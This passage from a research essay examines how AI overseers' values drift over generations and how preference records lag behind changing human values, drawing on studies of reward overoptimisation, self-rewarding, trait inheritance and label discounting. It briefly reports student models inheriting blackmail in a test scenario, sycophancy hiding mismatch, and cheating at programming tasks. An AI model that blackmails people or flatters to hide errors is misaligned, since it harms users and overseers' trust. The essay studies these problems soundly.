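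This design let Wolf and colleagues check the gold model's scores throughout training, which would be very expensive with real people. In the first round, the language model's gold score fell below zero once training had moved it far enough from its original behaviour. By the fourth round, versions that restarted from the original language model each time still had a positive score at that distance. The small reward model's scores now agreed more closely with the gold model's on the kinds of answers the language model was producing.

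Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested. Part of the problem was not visible in average scores, because the spread of the small model's scores diverged again from the spread of the gold scores under heavy optimisation, even in later rounds.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones, but by the fourth round this meant using 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Wolf and colleagues also tried mixing old and new labels while holding the total constant, and this worked only slightly better than using the newest labels alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more labels.

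Fresh labels did not always repair a system that had already gone wrong. When the researchers continued training the previous round's language model instead of restarting, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round despite the new labels. Blending the previous model with its own starting point gave steadier progress, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting was the most reliable method because it discarded the previous model's faults, though it also discarded its progress. Larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, gave better results throughout.

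The gold model is itself a learned model of preferences, so strictly speaking these were AI labels. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to agree with a large one, but it does not show how well the large one agrees with people. It gives a good idea of what repeated labelling can do when the labels come from a reliable source that is always available.

The gold model's preferences also never change, so its first-round labels are still valid in the fourth round. People's preferences might change. Keeping every label is the best policy for a judge with fixed preferences, but it could be a poor one when preferences shift. Suppose people preferred bad news to be given plainly in the first two rounds and more gently in the last two. A reward model trained on all four rounds would have equal numbers of labels for each style and score the two the same, while one trained only on the latest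 round would follow the change.

### Loops in which a model grades itself

Some researchers have tried to train models without new outside labels. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that human labels may limit a system to human performance, and that a reward model frozen before training can't improve as the system does. They had one model write several answers to a prompt and score them, then trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers chosen by those scores. The improved model then repeated the process.

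After three rounds, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Yuan and colleagues also reported that the model had become better at judging answers. If that improvement held for judgments of human preferences, later levels could correct some of the errors they inherit. But AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers, so the leaderboard result mainly shows that another AI judge rated the new answers higher. Since AI judges make many of the same errors, some of the gain could come from features that raise their ratings but that people wouldn't notice or value.

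Self-grading has done less well where researchers can check the answers. Mathematics, like Go, offers an outside check that human preferences lack. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier versions of the method performed poorly on mathematics, and proposes that the model judge each step of its reasoning. It also describes a variant in which the model grades its own grading.

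*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version of the loop, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model would have written it:

reward(answer) = ln P(answer | prompt)

Training on this reward makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose a model answers gently 60 per cent of the time and bluntly 40 per cent, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If each round of training raises the odds to the power 1.5, the share of gentle answers grows to 65, 71 and then 80 per cent over three rounds.

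A shift toward gentler answers is an improvement if users prefer them and a deterioration if users prefer blunt ones. Self-rewarding provides no way to distinguish the two cases, because the reward depends only on what the model already tends to say. It can still help when a model's most likely answer is usually right, because it then removes scattered mistakes. The method therefore relies on the first model having been mostly right about what people prefer.

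Theory gives some reason to expect that such loops strengthen a model's initial biases. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that the theorem of Griffiths and Kalish applies to repeated self-training, provided that models learn from examples roughly as Bayesian learners would. Under that condition, each round moves the model further towards its prior assumptions. The paper's own results are more mixed, as some features of the models' language did not change steadily in one direction. By contrast, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggests that rounds of training after the first add little, since an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

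### Where training sets a model's values

Labels affect a chain of overseers only if they change the values of the systems trained on them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured when this happens during training. They use "value drift" to mean any change in a model's stance on a contested subject, whether towards people's values or away from them.

The researchers trained four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on comparisons between answers (preference training). At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, drawn from the PRISM dataset. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 classifications and found 92 per cent agreement.

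Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the example answers. Training one small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, hardly raised its share of neutral answers but increased its share of supportive ones by 15 points. About 72 per cent of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

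Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but their answers also unintentionally taught stances on immigration. Earlier models had generated those answers, so the new models were picking up secondhand values before any judge had compared two of their outputs.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training on two popular datasets caused "minimal to no value drift", but by their own figures it changed some values. On one dataset, the share of neutral answers fell by 5 to 24 percentage points in all nine combinations of three training methods and three topics. Support on climate change rose by 27 points under one method, more than the 15-point change they attribute to fine-tuning on Alpaca. Still, preference training generally had a smaller effect than fine-tuning.

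They argue that the effect is smaller because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance. If two answers about immigration are both neutral and one is better written, the comparison teaches the model about writing rather than which stance to take.

To test this, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO, which trains directly on comparisons, raised support on immigration by 53 points in the small Llama model. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because the earlier fine-tuning had made such answers unlikely. SIMPO, a related method, raised support by 15 points. PPO, which trains against a separate reward model, changed it by 2 points at most. PPO penalises a model for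 moving away from its fine-tuned behaviour, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

An AI overseer could therefore know that people's values had changed and still have little influence on its successor. If it can only choose between two answers that both reflect the old values, its labels carry almost no information about the new ones. It would need pairs of answers that differ on the values that changed, or better example answers for fine-tuning. These results come from small models, and the study didn't test whether any of the changes brought a model closer to the values of the people it serves.

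A comparison at Google suggests that the pattern may extend to much larger systems. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two kinds scored much the same on tests of moral dilemmas, needless refusals, unsafe answers and cheating at a programming task. The update is informal, and the researchers warn against assuming that other model families behave the same way. The tests also measured safety behaviour rather than knowledge of what people prefer.

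### Traits inherited from a model's answers

If example answers set a model's values, it matters which model writes them. The same team tested this in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of the open model Olmo 3 and collected several sets of answers to them. One set was the original answers, written by two other models, and another was newly written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then trained a separate copy of Gemini 3 Flash on each set, starting from a version that had only been through pre-training.

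The researchers tracked three unwanted traits: disbelief that the year is 2026, blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly calls an answer wrong. The copy trained on Gemini's answers showed the disbelief and the blackmail, while the copy trained on the original Olmo answers largely did not. Copies trained on answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also picked up more of these traits when the teacher showed them more strongly. Distress depended little on which model had written the answers.

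Traits changed in strength when students inherited them from their teachers. The students doubted the date less than their teachers did but resorted to blackmail more. In the model of corrected errors, the inherited error shrank in the first case. In the second, either training enlarged it or the student added some of its own. A single correction rate for a whole chain wouldn't capture this difference, and one generation isn't enough to show whether either trend would continue.

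Deleting the suspicious examples barely helped. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. When the researchers removed those prompts, the student trained on Gemini's remaining answers still showed doubt about the year. When they kept the prompts but substituted Olmo's answers, the doubt went away. The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The teacher's other answers are enough to pass on the behavior, and the researchers don't know which features of those answers are responsible. To stop a student from inheriting a fault, a developer may need to replace the suspicious answers with good ones from another source.

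This is direct evidence that one model's dispositions can pass to another through training data, but the data consisted of whole answers, and an AI label carries far less information. The effect of inherited labels could therefore be weaker, or it could be just as strong over enough comparisons if the judge's errors are all in the same direction.

### Changes between released versions

Studies of successive releases cover more generations but have less control over what changes between them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Naser (2026) traced moral values across released editions of 14 models. It also describes an experiment that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

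*The Moving Target* compared three successive generations of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness, with 36,000 decisions in all. Scores changed between consecutive generations by much more than chance would explain, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next version in the same line.

It is less clear whether the values of newer and more capable models move closer to people's or further away. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Compared with those Americans, most models favoured care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity, and the more capable models differed more from the public. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of many such tests, instead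 reports that larger models generally come closer to "desirable human values". It also found trends in values between versions of the same model family.

Both findings can be true, because the values researchers consider desirable aren't always the ones a population holds. A model might become fairer by the researchers' standard while becoming less representative of Americans. Whether that is an improvement depends on the overseer's purpose. If it is meant to stand in for the public's judgment, it should be judged by how closely its values match the public's.

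Small changes between versions are hard to measure because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. In one comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Kaplan cites, the same version gave different answers to 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of repeated questions. Kaplan recommends comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, before comparing versions. An AI judge with a constant bias can still measure changes in qualities it can detect, because the bias cancels when the same judge rates both versions. If developers replace the judge between versions, they lose this advantage.

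Reasoning can also hide a change in a model's behavior. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, on medical advice with varying shares of harmful examples. Until three quarters of the examples were harmful, the models' answers to questions about self-interest and oversight looked no worse than those of a model trained on good advice. With reasoning switched off, the same models' answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful examples rose. An audit that tested successive overseers in only one of these settings could miss such a change.

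Even a reliable finding that values changed between releases wouldn't identify the cause, because developers may change the training text, example answers, labels, training method and model size from one version to the next. Neither these comparisons nor the experiments by Wolf, Bhatia and Google DeepMind isolate inherited AI labels as the cause of a change in values.

A direct test would start two chains from the same model and give them the same prompts and candidate answers. People would label the answers at every generation of one chain but only at the first generation of the other, where each later model would learn from its predecessor's labels. A new group of people would then judge both chains' final models. The candidate answers would have to differ in the values they express, since otherwise the models could learn little from either set of labels. At the scale Wolf and colleagues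 used, four rounds for the human chain would take 4,000 comparisons, about 3 per cent of the number people made for the Constitutional AI study.

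## How a fixed record of preferences falls behind changing values

People change their preferences, unlike the gold model in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, so a record of their judgments can become wrong even if every label was accurate when they gave it. The size of the error depends on how fast their values change and how quickly developers update the overseer.

### The size of the lag

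Suppose people's values move in one direction at a steady speed, v. A snapshot stays where it is, so after time t

error of a snapshot = v × t

Now suppose developers keep collecting judgments, and each update moves the overseer's picture a share r of the way towards people's current values. The gap grows by v between updates, and each update removes a share r of it. When these two amounts are equal, the gap stops growing, so it settles at

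gap of an updated model = v / r

This is the earlier formula, b/c, for a chain that corrects inherited errors, with the speed of change replacing b, the bias that each level adds.

Suppose 80 per cent of patients want to hear bad news plainly, and the figure falls by 2 points a year. After ten years it is 60 per cent, but a record made at the start still shows 80. A model that halves its error once a year is never more than 4 points out. In the long run, it is 4 points behind just before each update and 2 points behind just after.

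Dividing the gap by the speed gives 1/r, the length of the delay. Just before each update, this model applies the standard from two years earlier, however fast patients' views are changing. The harm from this delay is small when views change slowly and grows as they change faster.

A snapshot of preferences goes out of date more slowly when they change in no consistent direction. If the figure moved up or down by 2 points a year at random, many of the movements would cancel out, and the snapshot would typically be off by 10 points after 25 years. Steady movement in one direction would put it off by 50 points.

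Delays add up in recursive oversight if only the first level learns directly from people. Each later level then trails the one before it by v/r, so level k trails people by k × v/r. In the example, the fifth level would be 20 points, or ten years, behind people, although neighbouring levels would differ by only 4 points.

Collecting new judgments doesn't guarantee a high r, since a model can have the new information and still answer using the old information. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests for this with simulated users whose preferences change over six months. When a preference has changed, the original appears among the wrong answers. This helps researchers distinguish a model that failed to update from one that never saw the preference or retrieved the wrong one.

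### Assistants that pull their users back

So far, people's values have changed independently of AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes another possibility, "performative target shift", in which an AI system's actions change the preferences that people later judge it by. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model one version of this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), where a personal assistant draws its user back towards its older understanding of her preferences.

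Their model tracks three things. V is the user's current values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in her present circumstances. At each step,

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = r × (V − M)

As before, α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, w is how quickly she learns from experience, and r is the assistant's update rate. The paper calls α "alignment strength" but notes that this usage may not be standard.

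Imagine a woman who has always shared her location freely. Stalkers in her city have begun to exploit such data, and she gradually learns that she should be more cautious. Her assistant has learned from years of her carefree choices, so it keeps suggesting that she share.

If circumstances move at a steady speed v, the user and the assistant eventually move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The second equation then gives a gap of v/r between them. At that distance, the assistant pulls her back by α × v/r at each step, so she has to be further from E for her own learning to make up the difference. The result is

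user's lag behind circumstances = v × (α + r) / (r × w)

assistant's lag behind circumstances = v × (α + r + w) / (r × w)

gap between user and assistant = v / r

The paper's default settings include a drift of 0.002 per step, an update rate of 0.1 and a learning weight of 0.05. With drift in a constant direction, they give these values:

| AI influence (α) | User's lag | Assistant's lag | Gap between user and assistant |
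|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Raising the influence from 0 to 0.1 doubles the user's lag, but the gap between her and the assistant stays at 0.02. Developers usually measure alignment by that gap, so their measure does not detect the added lag. The user gets no warning either. In the model, she decides how much to rely on the assistant by how well it matches her current values, and at a gap of 0.02 she uses it 99.8 per cent of the time. Tomašev and his co-authors call this a trust trap. A sycophantic assistant makes the trap worse by hiding the mismatch.

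The model measures how well her values suit her circumstances as exp(−2 × lag²), which is 1 for a perfect fit. She loses 0.3 per cent of that maximum without AI influence, only 1.3 per cent with the default influence, and nearly 8 per cent with an influence of 0.4. Faster updating reduces her lag, which falls from 0.08 to 0.048 if r rises from 0.1 to 0.5 at the default influence.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, more influence always increases total error. This follows largely from their model's assumption that the assistant knows only what the user has already shown it, so its influence can only slow her learning. A real assistant might warn her about the stalkers, which would speed up her learning. If such warnings doubled w, her lag would return to 0.04 even with an influence of 0.1.

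The opposite could also happen if a user gets much of her information about the world through the assistant. In an extension of the model that covers this case, her lag grows from 0.08 to 0.18 when the assistant's old picture of her shapes half of what she learns.

Nobody has measured α for a real assistant. The paper cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is good evidence that AI can change minds, but the conversations moved people away from their earlier views, whereas the model assumes a pull back towards them.

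#### Shared standards

Circumstances also depend partly on what people value, because institutions respond to public opinion. Another extension lets E move towards the population's average values at a rate κ. With κ at 0.05 and no AI influence, this halves the speed of change, from 0.002 to 0.001. With the default AI influence, the speed falls to about 0.0007.

The gap between users and assistants then shrinks from 0.01 to about 0.007, because slower change is easier to follow. A developer who tracked only that gap would conclude that alignment had improved, when the assistants had instead slowed change across the whole society.

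Unlike these assistants, most AI overseers apply one standard to everybody. The closest case in the paper is an assistant whose picture moves partly towards its user's values and partly towards a fixed constitution written by the developer. Suppose both pulls are 0.1 and the other settings keep their defaults. If circumstances settle one unit away from the constitution, the user's values end up halfway between the two. The gap between the user's values and circumstances then remains until someone revises the constitution, whereas the lag caused by a purely personal assistant disappears once circumstances stop moving.

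Assistants that learn from each other also fail to match their users' values. If two users hold fixed values of +1 and −1, and each assistant learns from the other as fast as from its own user, the assistants settle at +⅓ and −⅓. Each is then ⅔ away from its own user, the same distance as from the other assistant.

### Sudden changes

Circumstances can also change abruptly, as when an epidemic alters what people expect of each other. Tomašev's team studied this by simulating 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. Values had 60 dimensions, 40 common to the whole society and 20 specific to local groups. The researchers moved the best values on the common dimensions by 0.8 units in a single step, then counted the steps until the population's average benefit returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level.

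Recovery took longer the more influence the assistants had, and much longer when their influence was above 0.25 and the update rate was below 0.1. Under those conditions, the assistants pull strongly towards outdated preferences. Faster updating removed much of the delay.

In a harsher test, the best values shifted by 1.5 units at step 30 of 150. A population with an influence of 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with an influence of 0.5 stayed far from the new best values. Its members kept using their assistants heavily because members and assistants were out of date in the same way.

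The paper's own mathematics implies that the second population recovers slowly, although the paper describes it as trapped. One of its theorems shows that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away. At the default settings, the equations imply that a user makes up half the distance in about 14 steps without AI influence, 25 with an influence of 0.1, and 80 with an influence of 0.5. After the 120 steps that remained in this test, about 6 per cent of the distance would be left at the weaker influence and 37 per cent at the stronger. A longer run would have shown further recovery.

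Slow recovery could still be a serious problem. A step has no set length in the model, but if each one were a month, 80 steps would take almost seven years.

#### Influence that varies

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero conclude that an assistant's influence should vary with its user's situation, which they call adaptive alignment. Their rule is

change in α = −η × α × (user's lag)² + κ × (normal level − α)

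The first term reduces the influence when the user is far behind her circumstances, and the second restores it once she has caught up. Here κ is the speed at which the influence returns, not the responsiveness of institutions.

The paper compared this rule with a fixed influence of 0.8 after a sudden change in the user's values. The user with the adaptive assistant reached the new values much sooner. But if the assistant's update rate stayed low, its estimate of her values remained near the old ones, and it pulled her back toward them when its influence returned. Raising the update rate during the change largely prevented this. The paper warns that rapid adjustments could also make real systems swing back and forth.

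A more basic obstacle is that the rule depends on the user's lag behind E, which nobody can observe, so developers would need a substitute. One candidate is the gap between the user and the assistant, which widens for a while after a shock and could serve as an alarm. The gap would not help with gradual change, because under steady drift it is the same at every level of influence.

### Whether circumstances determine the right values

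The case against strong influence also assumes that people's values ought to move to E. Tomašev and colleagues justify this by treating norms as solutions to problems of living together, which means that new circumstances call for new norms. That is plausible for customs such as wearing a mask on a crowded train.

The idea that people's values should follow their circumstances is much less plausible when the powerful set those circumstances. If a government begins to reward people who inform on their neighbours, the values that best serve a person there will include a willingness to inform, so E moves in that direction. An assistant that kept its user loyal to her neighbours would count as harmful in this model. The paper acknowledges that its model doesn't distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that an attachment to older values might protect people when, for example, human rights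 are being eroded.

The assistant's pull protects the user fairly well against a short panic but poorly against a lasting regime. If E keeps moving at a steady speed, the default influence only increases the user's delay from 20 steps to 40, and she ends up in the same place. If the pressure arrives suddenly and stops after 20 steps, she moves about 63 per cent of the way towards informing without AI influence, 44 per cent with an influence of 0.1, and 20 per cent with an influence of 0.5.

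One alternative is to drop E and use people's own values as the standard, in line with their authority over their preferences. Only the gap between V and M would then matter, so the usual measure of alignment would be the right one. But any values a person held would be acceptable under this standard, even if her assistant had produced them.

It is better to compare her position with where she would have been without the assistant. In the example, the default influence keeps her 0.04 units behind that point. This calculation still uses E to describe the pressure on her, but it doesn't assume that E is good. It measures the assistant's influence, which is harmful or not depending on whether she would want it. Someone who has just stopped smoking may be glad of an assistant that holds her to last month's resolution, while someone who is slowly losing her faith may not want to be reminded of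 what she used to believe.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes a more ambitious approach called ProgressGym, which uses historical moral data to guide future decisions. A system that could predict where values are heading could lag behind them less. But it would overshoot when a trend stopped, and it would assume that the trend was progress.

### Ratings of the same idea, weeks apart

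To find out whether people's standards change, researchers have to ask them to judge the same thing more than once. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University rate research ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. Each wave included six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent paper in the participant's field. The idea from the paper was the control and was the same both times, but participants were not told that an idea would be repeated. They scored every idea for overall quality from 0 to 10 and on eight other scales, for 7,938 ratings in all.

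Between the waves, the researchers tuned an AI judge to the first set of ratings. For each participant, the judge then chose the six best ideas from the pool of 100 that had supplied the first six. If the tuning had worked and participants' standards hadn't changed, the second six should have scored higher.

The second set scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged control idea's score rose by 0.44 points over the same period. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each participant's change on the control, the apparent benefit of tuning disappeared, leaving an effect of −0.16 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

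On average, almost three of the six ideas appeared in both waves, which could have hidden an improvement. When the researchers left out the repeated ideas, the raw gain was 0.57 points, but the corrected gain was 0.12 and still indistinguishable from zero.

These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. The control's rise was not statistically significant (interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the average standard may not have moved. The corrected effect is also compatible with a real gain of 0.4 points or a larger loss. Each participant rated only one control idea, and subtracting the change in that rating adds its random error to the result. For any one person, a change would have to exceed about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale to be distinguishable from noise.

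The correction also assumes that a participant's standard shifts equally for both kinds of idea. That might be wrong, because the control ideas came from published papers and scored much higher than the AI ideas in both waves. Reading weaker ideas for a few weeks could have made the control ideas look better without changing how participants judged the AI ideas.

Still, the study shows how easily a developer could mistake a change in the judges for an improvement in the system. Without the control, the gain of 0.29 would have looked like modest progress. The relative importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably, so if anything about their judging changed, it was probably their general leniency.

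Much stronger evidence of moving standards comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare pairs of chatbot answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that visitors judged unchanged models more harshly month after month for over a year. Among those who voted over at least a month, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by about 1.9 percentage points a month. Later newcomers also started with higher standards than earlier ones. Measured changes in the prompts, the interface and the way the models ran did not account for the trend.

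At that speed, a year-old snapshot would be off by almost 23 points on how often neither answer is good enough. A model that halved its error every month would settle at an error of 3.8 points.

However, when visitors chose between two answers in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start. A reward model trained only on such choices would miss the change in standards, because lowering both scores equally leaves the Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged. This wouldn't matter to an overseer that only ranks answers, but one that decides whether an answer is good enough to release would keep approving work that people had come to reject.

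People's expectations of chatbots probably change faster than most of their values, since new models keep showing them something better. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a society's values as changing over years, decades or even centuries. But individuals can change sooner. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), models trained on some participants' earlier answers became less and less accurate at predicting their later ones in three of four settings, though such changes are hard to separate from noise.

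### Giving old labels less weight

Developers often train on labels collected over months or years. Ordinary methods treat old and new labels alike, even when people have changed their minds and the labels contradict each other. A simple remedy is to keep the old labels but give them less weight.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this to DPO, the method that trains a model directly on comparisons. Their version is called non-stationary DPO, because statisticians call a process non-stationary when its behaviour changes over time. It multiplies each label's effect on training by

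weight = γ^age

where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a label's age is the number of steps since the newest labels. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 14 steps, and after 50 steps it has 8 per cent left.

In the earlier example, people began to prefer gentle bad news to plain halfway through four rounds of labelling, so weighting the rounds equally left the two styles tied. With γ = 0.5, the rounds have weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the gentle style gets 80 per cent of the total weight.

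Discounting doesn't remove the lag. For a simple running average, a discount of γ is equivalent to an update rate of 1 − γ, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to r = 0.05 and a delay of about 20 steps. A stronger discount (a smaller γ) shortens the delay, but the model then relies on fewer labels, which increases random error.

#### Tests with simulated change

Son's team had no dataset in which people's preferences were known to have changed, so they made several. One used survey answers from different countries to shift preferences gradually, over 100 steps, from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. They kept only answers whose popularity differed between the two countries by at least 20 percentage points. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained with discounting, predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about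 55 per cent for ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend itself, didn't help much.

In the other datasets, the labels came from reward models instead of people, and they followed one reward model's preferences up to a certain step and another's after it. Discounting helped most when the switch came late and affected most of the labels, beating ordinary training by up to 20 points. In those cases, ordinary training mostly learned the old preferences because most of the labels came from them.

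For one of these datasets, the researchers set the discount using a formula that included the step at which preferences had changed. The formula gives γ = 0.76 for a change at step 81 and γ = 0.91 for a change at step 51. A developer with real labels wouldn't know when preferences had changed, or whether they had. But the exact value may not matter much, since accuracy in a small artificial test stayed above 80 per cent for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

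A simpler alternative is to use only the labels from a recent window. In the same artificial test, this eventually reached similar accuracy, but it needed more training and depended more on the window's length. The window had to be short enough to exclude contradictory old labels but long enough to leave enough labels to learn from.

#### The cost when values have not changed

If preferences have stayed the same, old labels are as good as new ones, and discounting them wastes information. Over 100 steps with equal numbers of labels, discounting with γ = 0.95 leaves about as much information as 39 steps of fully weighted labels. In a simple average, that makes the random error about 60 per cent larger.

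Son and colleagues saw no such loss in practice. On a dataset where preferences didn't change, discounted training matched ordinary training. They conclude that developers can safely use discounted training even if they don't know whether preferences have changed. That may be too general, because their language model experiments used 10,000 or more comparisons, probably enough to lose some without harm. Wolf and colleagues had only 1,000 per round, and the number of labels accounted for most of the difference in their results. Strong discounts also slowed training in the artificial test.

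The theoretical guarantee is also weaker. The paper proves an upper limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible one. With n labels, this limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for standard methods with fixed preferences. Halving the limit therefore takes sixteen times as many labels instead of four times. The proof also requires some labels from every step.

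In practice, labels on different subjects are rarely collected equally often. A developer may have asked people about euthanasia once, 50 steps ago, and about the tone of emails every week since. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, each label on euthanasia has 8 per cent of the weight of a new label on emails, even though nobody's view of euthanasia has changed. The trained model will then rely more on what it learned about euthanasia before preference training. Discounting each subject according to its own rate of change would avoid this, but someone would have to estimate those rates.

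#### When the starting model is out of date

New labels may also have little effect if training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. DPO penalises a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that came out of fine-tuning. Son's method changes the weight of the labels but keeps the same reference model throughout. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, preference training generally changed models' stances less than fine-tuning did, so discounting old labels might achieve little while the example answers used in fine-tuning still reflect the old values.

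*ATLAS* (2026) describes a method that replaces the reference model during training, after checking each candidate. In its theoretical analysis, a fixed reference can add the same error at every step when preferences change, so the total error grows in proportion to time. With regular replacement, the total grows more slowly. The analysis uses a simplified choice among a limited set of actions and omits the check on candidates, so it supports the idea but does not show that it works for language models. Replacing the reference also has a drawback, because a model that builds on its predecessor can keep the predecessor's faults, as happened in the four-round experiment.

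All these remedies depend on recent labels containing recent information about people. Human labels do, but an AI label made today may rest on human judgments from years ago. If developers discounted older labels by date alone, new AI labels would gradually outweigh the human labels that the AI had learned from, and the overseer's picture of people's preferences would seem up to date without containing anything new. To avoid this, developers would have to date each AI label by the human judgments behind it, which requires a record of where every label came from.

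## Telling real changes of value from noise and from the influence of AI

New labels help an overseer only if it can interpret those that contradict older ones. The person giving the labels may have changed her mind, been tired, or picked up the new answer from an AI system. If the overseer updates on every contradiction, it will fit noise, but if it ignores them all, it will rely on her preferences as they were when she gave the older labels.

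### Changed answers about kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and the number of alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis. Each session had 60 pairs. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients in random order so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions within two weeks.

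Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that differ from her usual answer. If she sees a case ten times and picks the same patient eight times, her instability is 20 per cent. Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 per cent. It was lowest when seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the facts were evenly split.

Model instability is a change in the rule a person seems to follow. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. They then applied the models from different sessions to 10,000 random pairs and measured how much more often they agreed than expected by chance. Someone can waver on close cases while their weights stay steady, or answer the six repeated cases consistently while starting to care more about children and less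 about years of life.

The models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. Each model was based on only 60 choices, so two models would disagree somewhat even if the person hadn't changed. But that kind of error shouldn't grow with time, so the decline in agreement is better evidence of change than the disagreement alone.

AI models trained to predict the choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The models may still have learned both groups' usual answers equally well. If one person departs from her usual answers 20 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, a model that always predicts each person's usual answer will have an error rate 15 points higher for the first person.

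### Considered change and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues call a change "legitimate" if, for example, someone's moral judgment has developed with experience and reflection. They call it "morally arbitrary" if it comes from something like fatigue or wandering attention. They want AI systems to follow legitimate changes and ignore morally arbitrary ones.

The order of a person's answers can help distinguish lasting change from random slips. Suppose one person chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times, while another alternates between them. Both have a response instability of 50 per cent, but only the first seems to have changed her mind. If five As and five Bs came in random order, the chance of their forming two unbroken blocks would be 1 in 126.

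A lasting change can still be arbitrary. Many participants, including those who were stable on both measures, relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. If they were saving effort, an overseer should prefer their earlier answers. But if they had worked out what mattered to them, like the developers who discovered their criteria while grading, it should prefer the later ones. The recorded choices are the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

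An overseer who mistakes noise for a real change of mind, or the reverse, can misjudge what a person wants. Suppose the overseer has nine answers from a person, each with a 20 per cent chance of being a random slip. The majority answer has only about a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, so it is more reliable than the latest answer. But if she instead changed her mind for good after the fifth answer, the majority is wrong and the latest answer is right.

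Two weeks is too short to detect most changes in a whole society's values. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said the law should recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2023. That is an average of 1.6 percentage points a year, or about 0.06 points in two weeks. Two polls of 1,000 people have to differ by about 4.4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and a trend of this speed takes almost three years to produce a difference that large.

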